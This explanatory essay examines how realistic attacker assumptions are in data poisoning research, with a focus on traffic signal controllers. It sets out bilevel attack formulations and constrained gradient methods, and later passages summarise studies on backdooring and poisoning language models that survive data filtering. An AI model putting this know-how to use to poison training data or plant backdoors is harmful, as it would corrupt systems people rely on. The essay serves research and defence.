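# How realistic are the attackers assumed in data poisoning research? Model knowledge, control of traffic signals, and detection of altered data

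## Data poisoning, threat models and traffic signal control

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of data so that a system trained on it gives wrong results. The idea comes from computer security. According to the US standards agency NIST (2025), the first attacks targeted software that generated signatures for recognising computer worms, in 2006, and spam filters, in 2008. Researchers have since poisoned image classifiers, speech systems and language models. They have also turned to road traffic, where the term has widened to also include feeding false data to a finished system while it runs.

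When a car stops over the sensor beneath a left-turn lane, the signal controller registers a request for a green arrow. An attacker who can make the sensor report cars that aren't there can repeatedly bring up the arrow for an empty lane while the cross street waits at red. If the city also stores the sensor's readings and trains a model on them once a year to predict the evening rush, an attacker could alter the stored readings instead. This wouldn't affect traffic that night, but the next year's model would base its predictions on false traffic data and would keep doing so long after the attacker had gone.

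### Two attacks under one name

Altering the stored readings is a training-time attack, while faking live readings is a decision-time attack. Traffic researchers also call the latter a falsified-data or false-data-injection attack.

Most machine learning research distinguishes poisoning from evasion. NIST reserves "poisoning" for attacks at the training stage and uses "evasion" for manipulated inputs to a finished model. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, a survey of more than 100 papers, define poisoning the same way, as do Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*. In the main survey for road traffic, *Data Poisoning Attacks in Intelligent Transportation Systems*, Wang, Wang and Ban (2024) apply the word to both, acknowledging "a little abuse of the terminology". They also find that most of the attacks in the transport literature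 happen at decision time. A paper on "poisoning" traffic signals will therefore often describe what machine learning researchers would call evasion.

This difference strongly affects how realistic an attack is. Several people may clean, label or check stored data in the months before anyone trains a model on it, while a live reading can change the lights within seconds, before anyone has looked at it. A live attacker can also see how the attack performs under real conditions and adjust it, as Wang and colleagues point out. An attacker who alters training data has to decide on the changes in advance and hope that the model turns out as planned.

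In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants hidden behaviour in a model during training and later sets it off with a particular input, the trigger. This requires access to both the training process and the model's later inputs. Backdoor attacks are rare in transport research. Wang and colleagues describe one study that targeted a learned controller for self-driving cars, with a pattern of braking and acceleration in the surrounding traffic as the trigger. Depending on the version of the attack, the car then either caused a wave of stop-and-go congestion or accelerated into the vehicle ahead.

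### What a threat model contains

A threat model describes what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Poisoning research usually splits an attack into goal, knowledge, capability and strategy, where strategy is the method for choosing which data to change and how.

Wang and colleagues give a toy example in which a support vector machine uses mobile data to classify vehicles as cars or trucks. This type of model draws a boundary between two groups and positions it using only the few data points closest to the gap between them. The attacker's goal is to cause as many errors as possible. The attacker has full knowledge of the model and the data, but the capability to alter only one vehicle's record, and only by a limited amount, so that the change doesn't stand out. The strategy is to use an algorithm that searches the permitted range for the most damaging position. Once the record moves there,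 it becomes one of the few points that fix the boundary. The boundary shifts, and a genuine vehicle near the old line ends up on the wrong side.

One altered record is enough here because the dataset is tiny and the attacker knows where every other point lies. Either assumption could fail in a real system.

The general version, which Wang and colleagues adapt from security research, is an optimisation problem with another one nested inside it:

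$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; O(V, M, \theta^*) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^* \in S(D_c \cup D_p^{\delta}, M, \theta)$$

$\delta$ is the change to the data, and $\Delta$ is the set of changes open to the attacker. $D_c$ is the clean data and $D_p^{\delta}$ the altered data. $S$ is the victim system, which uses a model $M$ to turn the mixture of clean and altered data into a result $\theta^*$. For a classifier, that result is a set of trained parameters, and for a signal controller, it is a sequence of green times that should keep delay low. $O$ measures the harm, using separate evaluation data $V$ where the victim is a trained model. The right-hand condition describes the system working normally on data that has been tampered with, and the left-hand side describes the attacker searching for the altered data that leads to the most harm.

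To solve this, the attacker has to predict what $S$ will produce for each candidate change, which requires knowledge of $S$. The attacker's capability is mostly described by $\Delta$. Much of the argument over realistic attackers is about what a researcher can fairly assume about $S$ and $\Delta$.

Attacks can be roughly divided into three kinds by how much the attacker knows about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about it, including the training data and the model's design and settings. In a grey-box attack, they know part of it, perhaps the design but not the trained parameters. In a black-box attack, they know little or nothing about it, though they may be able to send it inputs and observe its outputs. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical kind and says the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a system against the worst case.

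The same attack could be labelled black-box or grey-box, however. An attacker without access to the victim can train a surrogate model, a copy built from observation, and plan the attack on the copy in the hope that it also works on the victim. Cinà and colleagues class this as a black-box attack, while noting that it assumes partial knowledge of the training data or the target model. NIST lists access to similarly distributed data as a common grey-box assumption. A "black-box" result may therefore depend on an attacker who already knew a good deal about the data or the model.

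**Budget** is the limit on how many records an attacker may change and by how much. For training-time attacks, researchers usually state it as a share of the training set. Cinà and colleagues call budgets up to 10 percent small and up to 30 percent medium, which seem high if the training set is a whole city's detector archive. For signals, a more natural budget is the number of detectors or vehicles the attacker controls. The size limit usually takes the form $\|\delta\| \leq \epsilon$, meaning that the total change does not exceed some small number $\epsilon$. This limit is meant to keep the attack hidden, but a traffic engineer might still notice a change that is small in this mathematical sense.

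### One intersection, from sensor to light

Traffic data at a modern American intersection usually comes from induction loops or cameras. An induction loop is a coil of wire, buried in the road, whose inductance changes when the metal body of a car passes over it. Cameras are mounted on poles, and software finds the vehicles in their images. *Green Lights Forever* (Ghena, Beyer and colleagues, 2014), a security study of a working signal network in Michigan, reports that 79 percent of US detection systems use loops or video. These sensors typically connect directly to the controller, a computer in a metal cabinet at the roadside.

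Newer data comes from the vehicles. Probe data consists of positions and speeds gathered from phones or cars moving in traffic, and it often goes to a navigation company before it reaches a road agency. Connected vehicles broadcast their own position and speed, and a roadside radio unit can pass these messages to the controller. *Exposing Congestion Attack on Emerging Connected Vehicle based Traffic Signal Control* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2018) analysed a system of this type sponsored by the US Department of Transportation. A road agency owns its loops but not these vehicles, and a vehicle's owner may be the attacker.

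The signal system uses these inputs to estimate who is waiting. The simplest estimate is a "call", a flag in the controller showing that a vehicle or pedestrian is waiting for service. More elaborate systems estimate the whole queue. A loop detector at the stop line registers only the car on top of it, so software has to infer how far back the queue stretches, and errors in this estimate lead to badly timed greens.

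The controller then picks a phase, a timing unit that gives green to one or more movements, such as the northbound and southbound left turns. The *Traffic Signal Timing Manual*, an archived guide from the US Federal Highway Administration, describes how a detector-driven phase runs. The green lasts for at least a set minimum, and each new vehicle after that extends it. The phase ends if no vehicle arrives within a set gap, or at a set maximum if vehicles keep coming while others wait on a conflicting movement. The maximum is partly meant to guard against broken detectors, and it would also limit the effect of a detector that reports false data.

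The command passes through a malfunction management unit before it reaches the lamps. This is a separate piece of hardware with the permitted light combinations physically wired into it. If the controller signals conflicting greens, the unit overrides it and forces the lights into a safe state such as flashing red. It also intervenes when a yellow or red light is too short. Ghena and colleagues point out that the unit still allows timings that are safe but wasteful, such as very short greens.

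### Which controllers learn from data

Signal controllers differ in how much they depend on data, and most of them don't learn from it at all.

| Controller | How it sets green times | Live data it uses | Does it learn? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-time | Follows preset plans | None | No |
| Actuated | Applies fixed rules to detector calls | Detectors on some or all approaches | No |
| Adaptive | Recalculates timing with an algorithm as traffic changes | Detectors, sometimes vehicle messages | Not necessarily |
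| Learned | Follows a policy acquired by trial and error | Measurements of current traffic | Yes |

FHWA notes that fixed-time signals usually hold several timing plans for different periods of the day. They don't need detectors, so detector failures can't affect them, and by the same reasoning, neither can false live readings. An attacker could still corrupt the traffic counts engineers use to draw up the plans, but it would take a long time to cause congestion that way.

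Actuated signals are either semi-actuated, with detectors only on the minor movements and a default green for the main road, or fully actuated, with detectors for every movement. Both types respond to false calls, but neither has a training stage that an attacker could poison.

The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Adaptive Signals* (2025) describes adaptive control as gathering real-time traffic data, assessing performance with specialised algorithms and adjusting the signals accordingly. According to an older FHWA page, less than 1 percent of existing signals used it. The share is presumably higher now, but attack studies on adaptive control shouldn't be read as studies of the typical traffic light.

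Learned controllers are mostly a research subject. They use reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and gradually favours those that earn a better score, usually for reducing delay. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026), a learned controller was simulated at one intersection with a realistic eight-phase layout. It cut average delay by 11 to 32 percent across movements, compared with a well-tuned actuated signal, but the paper lists several obstacles to field use. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) also covers a single simulated intersection, and warns that improving one junction may just push the congestion to the next. Another open problem, according to *Systematic Analyses of Reinforcement Learning Controllers in Signalized Urban Corridors* (2026),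 is how such controllers perform under traffic demand outside their training set.

This leaves training-time poisoning with a surprisingly small target. Of the four controller types, only the learned one must have a training stage, and its training data comes mostly from a simulator. To poison that data, an attacker would have to gain access to the simulator or the demand records fed into it. Learned components elsewhere on the path are more likely targets, such as the software that recognises vehicles in camera images or a model that forecasts traffic across the city. Even an actuated signal with a camera may use a learned model to process the images before applying its fixed rules.

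### Where an attacker meets the chain

Any study of an attack on traffic signals must make assumptions about what the attacker knows, what the attacker controls and whether anyone notices. All three are in dispute, and Wang and colleagues think the assumptions in many studies favor the attacker too much.

Some of the knowledge is publicly available. Anyone can time the lights from the pavement, and anyone with a receiver can pick up the messages that connected vehicles broadcast. The control logic (the rules or learned policy that uses data to set green times), the queue estimate and the settings in the signal cabinet are harder to obtain. An attacker would have to steal these, infer them from the lights or do without them.

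Attacks get harder the closer they are to the signal itself. Sending false messages from one's own car, or running many false identities (Sybil identities) on a navigation service, requires no access to the road agency's equipment. Falsifying readings from a loop detector wired directly to the signal cabinet does require that access, and changing the signal timing requires access to the controller or its network. Altering training data requires access to an archive or to whoever supplies the data. Studies that let the attacker set any detector to any value ignore these differences.

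Different people could detect altered data at almost any point. A navigation company may filter out implausible location reports. Training data often passes through a multi-party pipeline, in which different organisations collect, clean, label and approve it. Any of them might spot a coarse perturbation, meaning a change crude enough to stand out from normal variation. At the roadside, the malfunction unit trips if the lights show an unsafe combination, and somebody then has to come out and reset it. The unit does not trip when a green arrow keeps coming up for an empty lane, so this would be noticed only if a driver complained or an engineer happened to be watching the camera feed.

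## The case for assuming the strongest attacker

Researchers can assume a white-box attacker without believing that real attackers know so much. Cinà and colleagues write that the white-box setting doesn't always represent practice, and Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Data poisoning attacks on traffic state estimation and prediction*, concede that it "may be unrealistic for many scenarios". They use it anyway because it tests the worst case, and because a defence that stops only an ignorant attacker may fail once somebody learns how it works.

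### Why designers shouldn't rely on secrecy

This argument is older than machine learning. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military communication system must not require secrecy and should cause no trouble if the enemy steals it. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, later shortened this to "The enemy knows the system being used". Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, trace how computer security adopted the idea. They grant that hiding a design helps, since an attacker first has to work out what the system is. But they object to relying on secrecy, because it leaves flaws in place and the people running the system may feel safer than they are.

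Secret designs also leak. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) assumes that attackers know its detector in full, partly because the code of many detectors is public, and partly because attackers could obtain the rest by inference or by breaking into a network. Insiders don't need to do either. Cinà and colleagues include the case of a client who outsources training to a company that turns out to be the attacker and knows everything about the model because it built it. Traffic agencies that buy software from contractors could face the same problem. Signal equipment can also stay in service for years, and its design would have to stay secret through every change of staff and supplier in that time.

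*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) still allows a defender to keep a small amount of information secret, provided the defender can easily replace it after a leak and an attacker can't extract it by querying the system. An encryption key meets both conditions, but a fixed random number added to every output does not, because anyone who knows what an output should have been can subtract that from the actual output to recover the number. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) follows the same convention by assuming an attacker who knows the whole architecture of the defence except for one secret string of bits, and who plans around the string's likely values.

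By this standard, a signal's control logic is a poor choice of thing to keep secret. Replacing it after a leak could mean re-engineering the junction, whereas a city can change a password in a minute. Anyone standing on the pavement can also see the logic's output by watching the lights.

Kerckhoffs's principle only partly justifies assuming a white-box attacker, though. It covers the design of a system, while a white-box poisoner also knows the trained parameters and every training record. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010), an early study of poisoning, starts from the principle and ends by assuming that the attacker has "precise knowledge of the trained model at any time". This is a much stronger assumption, since an attacker could know that a city predicts traffic with a certain type of regression without knowing last Tuesday's readings from every loop detector.

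Assuming a fully informed attacker is justified because such an attacker can do anything an uninformed one can, if only by ignoring what they know. A defence that holds against the informed attacker therefore also holds against the uninformed one, provided both have the same budget. But, as Carlini and colleagues stress, a defence that stops a black-box attacker may still fail against a white-box one.

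They also argue that studying the worst case is useful even without an attacker, because it can reveal faults that random tests would probably miss. Suppose a system fails once in a billion random situations. A million random tests have less than a 0.1 percent chance of revealing the fault, whereas someone deliberately searching for a failure might find it quickly. For a signal controller, such a search could find a combination of broken detectors that nobody had thought to test.

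### Defences that passed easy tests

Defences have a poor record against adaptive attacks, which are designed to get around a particular defence. That record is probably the best evidence for assuming the strongest attacker.

Most of the case for assuming the strongest attacker comes from decision-time attacks. Many of these follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the model's error fastest. Some defences appeared to work because they scrambled the gradient, which made standard attacks fail. The model's weak spots remained, and an attacker who knew about the defence could find them by querying the model or measuring the error in another way. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) demonstrates attacks on seven defences and recommends that any threat model assume the attacker at least knows the architecture and training algorithm and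 can send queries.

Defence papers then began to include adaptive attacks, but these were not enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) bypassed thirteen defences recently published at leading conferences, even though the papers proposing them had attempted adaptive tests. No single strategy would have beaten all thirteen, so the attackers had to study each defence and tune the attack to it.

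Research on training-time attacks has the same gap in testing. *SoK* (2025, short for "systematisation of knowledge"), a review of how researchers evaluate backdoor defences, found that they considered an adaptive attacker for only about 58 percent of proposed defences. The share was roughly 67 percent at security conferences and 55 percent at AI conferences. Papers that do consider an adaptive attacker tend to assume a strong one. In *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026), the attacker has all of the clean data and knows both the model's architecture and the defence, but can't interfere with training after releasing the poisoned data.

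I think this means that tests against only weak attacks don't show that a defence works. But these results don't tell us how often real attackers would succeed, because the people who broke these defences were specialists who had studied them closely.

### The worst case as a two-level problem

The previous section described the worst case as one optimisation problem nested inside another, but left the victim's side as a black box $S$. Wang and colleagues open it up:

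$$\max_{x} \; G(x, \hat{y}(x)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x - \bar{x}\| \leq \epsilon, \;\; x \in X$$

$$\hat{y}(x) = \arg\min_{y} \; g_0(x, y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_i(x,y) \leq 0 \;\; (i \leq r), \quad g_i(x,y) = 0 \;\; (i > r)$$

In the second line, the victim takes the altered data $x$ and picks the result $y$ with the smallest error $g_0$ among those that satisfy its constraints $g_i$. The attacker, in the first line, can influence $\hat{y}$ only by choosing $x$, because the victim's own fitting procedure determines $\hat{y}$.

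Nearly every term stands for something the attacker would have to find out:

| Term | Meaning | What the attacker needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| $\bar{x}$ | The original data | The records themselves, or a similar set |
| $g_0$ | The error the victim minimises | The type of model and how it learns |
| $g_i$ | The victim's constraints | Limits built into the model, such as a maximum green time |
| $\hat{y}(x)$ | The fitted result | All of the above, or a way to observe the result |
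| $G$ | The harm | How the result affects traffic |
| $\epsilon$, $X$ | The budget and the permitted changes | What the attacker can alter, and how much would look suspicious |

An attacker who lacks some of this knowledge can estimate it. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, studied training-time attacks on linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data. Their white-box attacker knows the training data, the learning algorithm, the features it uses and the trained parameters. Their black-box attacker lacks the training data and the trained parameters, but solves the same two-level optimisation problem on a substitute dataset. That attacker still knows the algorithm and the features, so "black-box" again overstates how little the attacker knows. In a medical example, their optimised attack changed the predicted dose of warfarin, a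 blood thinner, by an average of 93 percent for three quarters of patients.

The formula also works for controllers. *Poisoning Attacks against Data-Driven Control Methods* (Russo and Proutiere, 2021) describes training-time attacks on methods that compute a controller from a batch of recorded data. The attacker can read the data and knows what the designer is trying to minimise, but has no knowledge of the machine being controlled. The budget limits both the share of data points the attacker may alter and the total size of the change. In simulation, very small changes made some controllers unstable. The experiments covered general control problems rather than traffic signals, but they show that an attacker with full knowledge of the data can do serious damage without any knowledge of the physical system.

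### Why ordinary gradients fail on traffic models

The standard way to look for the worst case is to climb towards it. The attacker works out the gradient of the harm, alters the data slightly in that direction, refits the victim's model and repeats. If the harm depends on the data only through the fitted result, the chain rule splits the gradient in two:

$$\nabla_x G = \nabla_y G \cdot \nabla_x \hat{y}$$

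The first factor is easy, because the attacker chose $G$. The second describes how the fitted result moves when the data moves. For a model without constraints, whose error $g_0$ is smooth and bowl-shaped, the best fit sits at the bottom of the bowl, where the slope is zero: $\nabla_y g_0(x, \hat{y}) = 0$. Differentiating this condition gives

$$\nabla_x \hat{y} = -\left[\nabla^2_{yy} g_0\right]^{-1} \nabla^2_{yx} g_0$$

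Traffic models often have constraints. A model that estimates queues at a signal has to respect the minimum and maximum green times and keep a plausible distance between cars. *Model-Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks against ITS Applications with Provable Convergence* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two problems these constraints cause ("ITS" stands for intelligent transportation systems). When a constraint stops the fit from reaching the minimum of the loss, the slope there isn't zero, so the condition the formula is based on is false. The fitted result can also have a kink where a constraint begins to bind, and it has no gradient at that point.

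Their small example makes this concrete. The data is a single number $x$, which starts at 0 and which the attacker can move anywhere between −1 and 1. The victim picks the smallest $y$ that satisfies both $x + y \geq 0$ and $y - x \geq 0$. In other words, $y$ must be at least $-x$ and at least $x$, so the fitted value is $\hat{y} = |x|$. The attacker wants to maximise $x + 2\hat{y}$:

$$G(x) = x + 2|x| = \begin{cases} 3x & \text{if } x \geq 0 \\ -x & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

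Moving right to $x = 1$ yields 3, and moving left to $x = -1$ yields 1. At the starting point, the graph has a slope of 3 on one side and −1 on the other, so there is no single gradient to follow.

The semi-derivative replaces it. Instead of asking for one slope, the attacker picks a direction $\Delta x$ and measures how fast the harm changes when the data moves that way only:

$$DG(x)(\Delta x) = \lim_{t \to 0^+} \frac{G(x + t\,\Delta x) - G(x)}{t}$$

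At $x = 0$ this equals 3 for a move to the right and 1 for a move to the left. Both directions do harm, but the attacker should go right.

The attacker knows this from knowing the model. Suppose they knew about the first constraint but not the second. They would take the fitted value to be $-x$, calculate the harm as $-x$ and move left, doing only a third of the possible damage. An attacker who knew nothing and tossed a coin would do 2 units of damage on average. Ignorance therefore weakens this attack but doesn't make it harmless. An attacker who could try both directions and watch the result wouldn't need to know the model. Experiments are needed to measure how much knowledge helps against real systems.

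For a full-sized model, the attacker can't read the answer off a graph, so the method in the 2025 paper builds a simpler problem around the current fit. It approximates the error with a quadratic and the constraints with straight lines. Constraints that firmly hold the fit in place stay in force, those that only just touch it may stay in force or drop out, and the attacker ignores the rest. Solving this problem for a small change in the data gives the resulting change in the fit. The attacker then finds the record with the most influence, moves it in the most damaging direction, refits the model and repeats the process.

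This method works only if the fit is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that the fitted result moves at most $K$ times as far as the data does, for some fixed number $K$. The model must also have a unique best fit nearby, which a neural network may not have.

Even then, the search can miss the worst case. If the small example started at $x = -0.1$ instead of 0, small steps to the right would reduce the harm at first, so the attacker would go left and stop at a harm of 1, never finding the harm of 3 on the right.

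The 2025 paper proves that its method reaches the attacker's target in attacks that steer the model towards a chosen result. Each step shrinks the remaining distance to the target by at least a fixed proportion. But the proof assumes that this distance is strongly convex in the data, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction. That can't be strictly true of the support vector machine in the paper's own experiment because, as the first section explained, only a few records near the boundary determine where it lies. Slightly moving any other record leaves the boundary unchanged, so the distance is flat in those directions. The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee the success seen in the experiment.

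### White-box attacks on lane changes, queues and trucks

That experiment was a training-time attack on a model that detects lane changes. The data came from the US-101 freeway portion of NGSIM, a US government collection of vehicle trajectories recorded every tenth of a second. The model, a linear support vector machine, classified vehicles using their sideways speed and their distance from the vehicle ahead. On clean data it had a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.93, meaning that every lane change it reported was real and that it detected 93 percent of actual lane changes.

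The trained model gave sideways speed a weight of −7.64 and distance a weight of −13.34. The attacker, who knew the model and all of its training data, wanted to make the two weights equal. Limits on each feature kept the altered records physically possible. Wang and colleagues reached the target by slightly altering four records, which visibly rotated the boundary. The ordinary gradient method moved toward the target more slowly and stalled after a few steps.

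Four records is a small number, but the paper doesn't give the size of the training set, so readers can't work out what share of the data that is. Nor does it report how many lane changes the poisoned model got wrong. Equal weights are a convenient target for showing that the attacker can steer the model, but a real attacker would presumably care more about the errors.

The 2024 study gets closer to traffic signals. Feilong Wang, Xin Wang and Xuegang Ban, who wrote the survey that criticises generous assumptions about attackers, co-wrote both papers. The main model attacked in the 2024 study estimates queue length from probe data. For each signal cycle, it takes when each tracked vehicle arrived upstream and how long it took to get through the intersection. It then fits a straight line with slope $w$ and intercept $b$ to these points. The estimated queue is proportional to $-b/w$, the point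 where the line reaches zero.

This is best described as a decision-time attack, even though it corrupts a fit, because the model is refitted to live data in every cycle. It also requires the attacker to know a great deal. To calculate the best change to one vehicle's record, they need the current slope and intercept, which depend on every other tracked vehicle in the same cycle.

The attacker had to keep a minimum time gap between an altered vehicle and the vehicles in front and behind, both upstream and downstream. The attacker also had to keep the slope within a plausible range, since a queue that seemed to clear impossibly fast would reveal the attack. Wang and colleagues found that vehicles at the head and tail of the queue had far more influence on the estimate than those in the middle. Random noise had little effect.

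At first, an improved version of the gradient method did just as well as the semi-derivative method, because no constraint was active. At the 13th step, the slope hit its limit. The gradient method kept pushing records to tilt the line further, but the line could no longer tilt and slid sideways instead, partly undoing the earlier damage. The semi-derivative method switched to pushing records in the direction that slid the line the other way, and the error kept growing, though more slowly. As in the small example, but now with real traffic data, an attacker who ignored the constraint moved the wrong way.

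A max-pressure controller at a simulated intersection then used the false queue estimates. This adaptive design favours movements with long queues and room ahead. Total delay rose by an average of 8 percent under medium demand and 15 percent under high demand. It didn't change under low demand, because there were no queues to estimate. These increases are modest for an attacker with complete knowledge, and a driver might not notice them.

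The study also included a training-time attack on a model that uses GPS data to distinguish cars from trucks, a full-scale version of the toy example in the first section. When trained on unaltered data, the model relied mostly on changes in acceleration, with a weight of −11.2 against −2.5 for changes in deceleration. Altering six records made the weights equal, and two common anomaly detectors missed the altered records.

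Wang and colleagues then tried adding false records instead of altering existing ones, and compared their method with an earlier one that picks the most damaging record at each step. The earlier method needed only four new records, while theirs needed nine. But the detectors caught all of the earlier method's records, which looked very different from genuine data. Which attack is worst therefore depends on whether the attacker is limited only in the number of records or must also make them pass for real ones.

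### What a worst-case result proves

Worst-case analysis is attractive mainly because it can provide guarantees that also cover weaker attackers. Suppose a researcher proved that an attacker with full knowledge, altering up to five vehicles per cycle, could not raise delay at a junction by more than 15 percent. The city would then know that no attacker limited to five vehicles per cycle could exceed that figure, however much or little they knew.

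The attacks described above show that at least this much damage is possible, but a better search might find attacks that do more. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of research on attacks against machine learning, describes white-box tests as giving "empirical upper bounds" on the loss of performance, but this is right only if the attack found is close to the best one available. Carlini and colleagues note that the exact worst case is usually too hard to compute, and Russo and Proutiere's algorithm finds only local optima. The worst case at that simulated intersection under medium demand is therefore an increase in delay of at least 8 percent.

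Establishing a true upper limit on the damage an attacker can do requires a proof. If the fitted result is Lipschitz continuous in the data with constant $K$, an attacker who can change the data by at most $\epsilon$ can move the result by at most $K\epsilon$. With $K = 2$ and a budget of 0.1, that limit is 0.2. The limit is useful only if $K$ is small. Wang and colleagues found a $K$ above 20,000 in a regression that was deliberately designed badly, where shifting one data point by 1 moved the slope from 1,960 to −206. Jagielski and colleagues prove a different kind of limit for their defence, TRIM, which repeatedly refits a regression without the records that fit worst. They give an upper limit on its error when a fixed share of the training data is false.

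Either guarantee ends where the budget ends. A limit proved for five altered vehicles doesn't apply to an attacker who controls fifty.

The calculation also leaves out the probability that anyone will try the attack. Carlini and colleagues suggest that real adversaries may have little financial reason to trick a self-driving car into misreading a road sign, a popular example in their field. The same could be true of an attacker who would need a city's queue model, its constraints and the live positions of every tracked vehicle to add 8 percent to the delay at one junction.

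## The case that research assumes the wrong attacker

The attacker who added 8 percent to the delay at a simulated junction knew the victim's queue model, its constraints and the data from every tracked vehicle. Critics of this kind of research say that few real attackers could know or do so much. They also say that researchers give attackers plenty of knowledge but little access, when attackers with little knowledge but plenty of access might do more harm.

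### Too much knowledge and too much control

In their survey, Wang and colleagues argue that researchers often assume too strong an attacker. They think many researchers overstate what an attacker would know about a signal's control logic, or about how drivers would respond to a fake traffic jam. Researchers also tend to assume that detectors and controllers are easy to break into, and that the attacker can then set readings and timing parameters freely. In training-time attacks, several parties usually handle the data, and any of them might notice a crude change. Traffic patterns, road layouts and driving habits also keep changing, so an attack that works now may fail within months. Many papers don't explain why anyone would carry out the attack, although real attackers usually want something and may fear prosecution.

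These problems compound. Suppose an attack works only if the attacker knows the control logic, reaches the detectors and goes unnoticed, traffic is as expected, and drivers react as predicted. If each of these five conditions had an independent 50 percent chance of holding, all five would hold about 3 percent of the time. A simulation that assumes all five conditions measures the harm only in those cases. The conditions probably aren't independent, though, since someone who breaks into an agency's network may get access to both the control logic and the detectors.

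Wang and colleagues cite no studies for these points and don't measure any of them. Their own tentative risk ratings put false-data attacks on connected-vehicle signals in the most likely category, which is somewhat at odds with their complaint. They still value worst-case attacks as stress tests, but they want more studies in which the attacker can alter only a small fraction of the data or a limited number of detectors, and has to get past filters like those Google Maps uses to remove some false location reports.

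The worst-case assumption about an attacker's access may be fair for the equipment an agency buys today, though it was far-fetched for older equipment. Signal controllers used to be hard to reach, and a 2020 report by the US National Academies describes them as isolated even after the first digital roadside devices arrived. But according to the Federal Highway Administration's *Transportation Management Center Information Technology Security*, traffic management centres and roadside devices no longer work as closed systems.

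*Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) tested training-time attacks by someone who knew the training data and the model but not the defence. The attacks got past existing defences, and in some cases the defended model did worse than an undefended one. Automatic filters can therefore miss carefully chosen changes, although this attacker needed the training data to choose them.

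How much changing traffic hinders an attacker depends on the attack. An attacker working in real time can adjust, while false records in an archive affect every model later trained on them unless someone removes them.

Language model researchers are having much the same argument. *Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2025) compared the assumptions in earlier training-time and decision-time attacks, and found that most assume without proper justification that the attacker can insert or alter data. Developers filter the text they collect from the web and supervise the people who write and label data for later stages of training. Those later stages can also weaken poison inserted earlier. By then, the attacker has usually lost control of the data and may not know what the next stage involves.

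Yet some poisoned data survives cleaning. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes a training-time attack that withstood 11 defences applied to the data, including one in which another model paraphrased every sample. The attacker may also need little data. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports that 250 documents can be enough to plant a backdoor in a language model.

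### What 271 practitioners reported

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, tried to measure the gap between research and practice for AI in general. Between April and July 2023, they used social media, online communities and personal contacts to recruit people who work with AI. The 271 participants filled in an anonymous, unpaid questionnaire of 43 questions, though 70 answered only part of it. About half had models in production. Roughly 9 percent worked for the car industry or its suppliers, but the description of the sample doesn't mention road agencies.

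Grosse and colleagues examined the six most studied attacks on AI: poisoning, backdoors, evasion, and three that extract information. Those three give the attacker a working copy of the model, reveal whether a particular record was in the training data, or reveal general attributes of that data. For each attack, the researchers listed what an attacker must be able to see or change. They then asked practitioners whether an outsider could see or change those things in their own systems. They compared the answers with the assumptions that earlier reviews had collected from attack papers.

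| What an outsider can reach | Available | Not available |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 6.6% | 71.6% |
| The model itself | 7.7% | 75.5% |
| Sending inputs to the model | 39.5% | 48.1% |
| The model's outputs | 49.1% | 37% |

The remaining participants gave another answer or none. Only 1.8 percent reported that outsiders could reach all four, roughly what a white-box attacker would need. The conditions for a white-box evasion attack, in which the attacker can see the model and feed it inputs, existed in 4.1 percent of cases. The share rose to 34.6 percent when the attacker only needed to feed the model inputs.

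Grosse and colleagues also looked at how much data the attacker alters in poisoning research. In 13 of 16 published attacks, the attacker changed between 10 and 30 percent of the training data, and in the other three even more. The researchers compared this with how much of their training data practitioners took from public sources, which an outsider might be able to tamper with. About 30 percent of participants used no public data, about 20 percent used some but less than a tenth, and at most 11 percent fell in the range that most of the papers assumed. The researchers concluded that the papers assumed an attacker could alter more data than is realistic.

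That comparison leaves out the participants who rely heavily on public data. They belong in the count too, because an attacker who can reach half of a dataset can also alter a fifth of it. Adding them brings the share of participants with at least a tenth of their data from public sources to as much as 41 percent. But an attacker won't control everything a company takes from a public source, and the company may check the data before using it.

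The survey also shows why closed training data isn't necessarily safe. Of the participants who said outsiders couldn't reach their training data, at least 42 percent had taken some of it from public sources. Somebody could have altered that public data before they collected it. A road agency would face the same risk if it restricted access to its archive but filled it with probe data from phones.

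Grosse and colleagues found that all six attacks remain relevant, because at least some practitioners reported the access each one requires. This shows only that the attacks are possible somewhere, not that they are common or would succeed. Still, it is a reason not to dismiss poisoning as a problem confined to the laboratory. Attackers can also tamper with a ready-made model instead of the training data, and 48 percent of participants took models from third parties and trained them further.

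All of these figures cover only the channels that practitioners knew about in their own systems, so Grosse and colleagues warn that the real threat may be higher. They also asked participants how likely they were to notice an attack, but the answers clustered so evenly around the middle of the scale that they don't show whether people would spot altered data.

### What real attackers seem to do

Attackers may not need a sophisticated attack even where one is possible. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that most attackers use simple tricks and that security research pays too little attention to cost. They reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only 20 percent of the papers included experiments on real machine learning systems, and 27 percent didn't mention economics.

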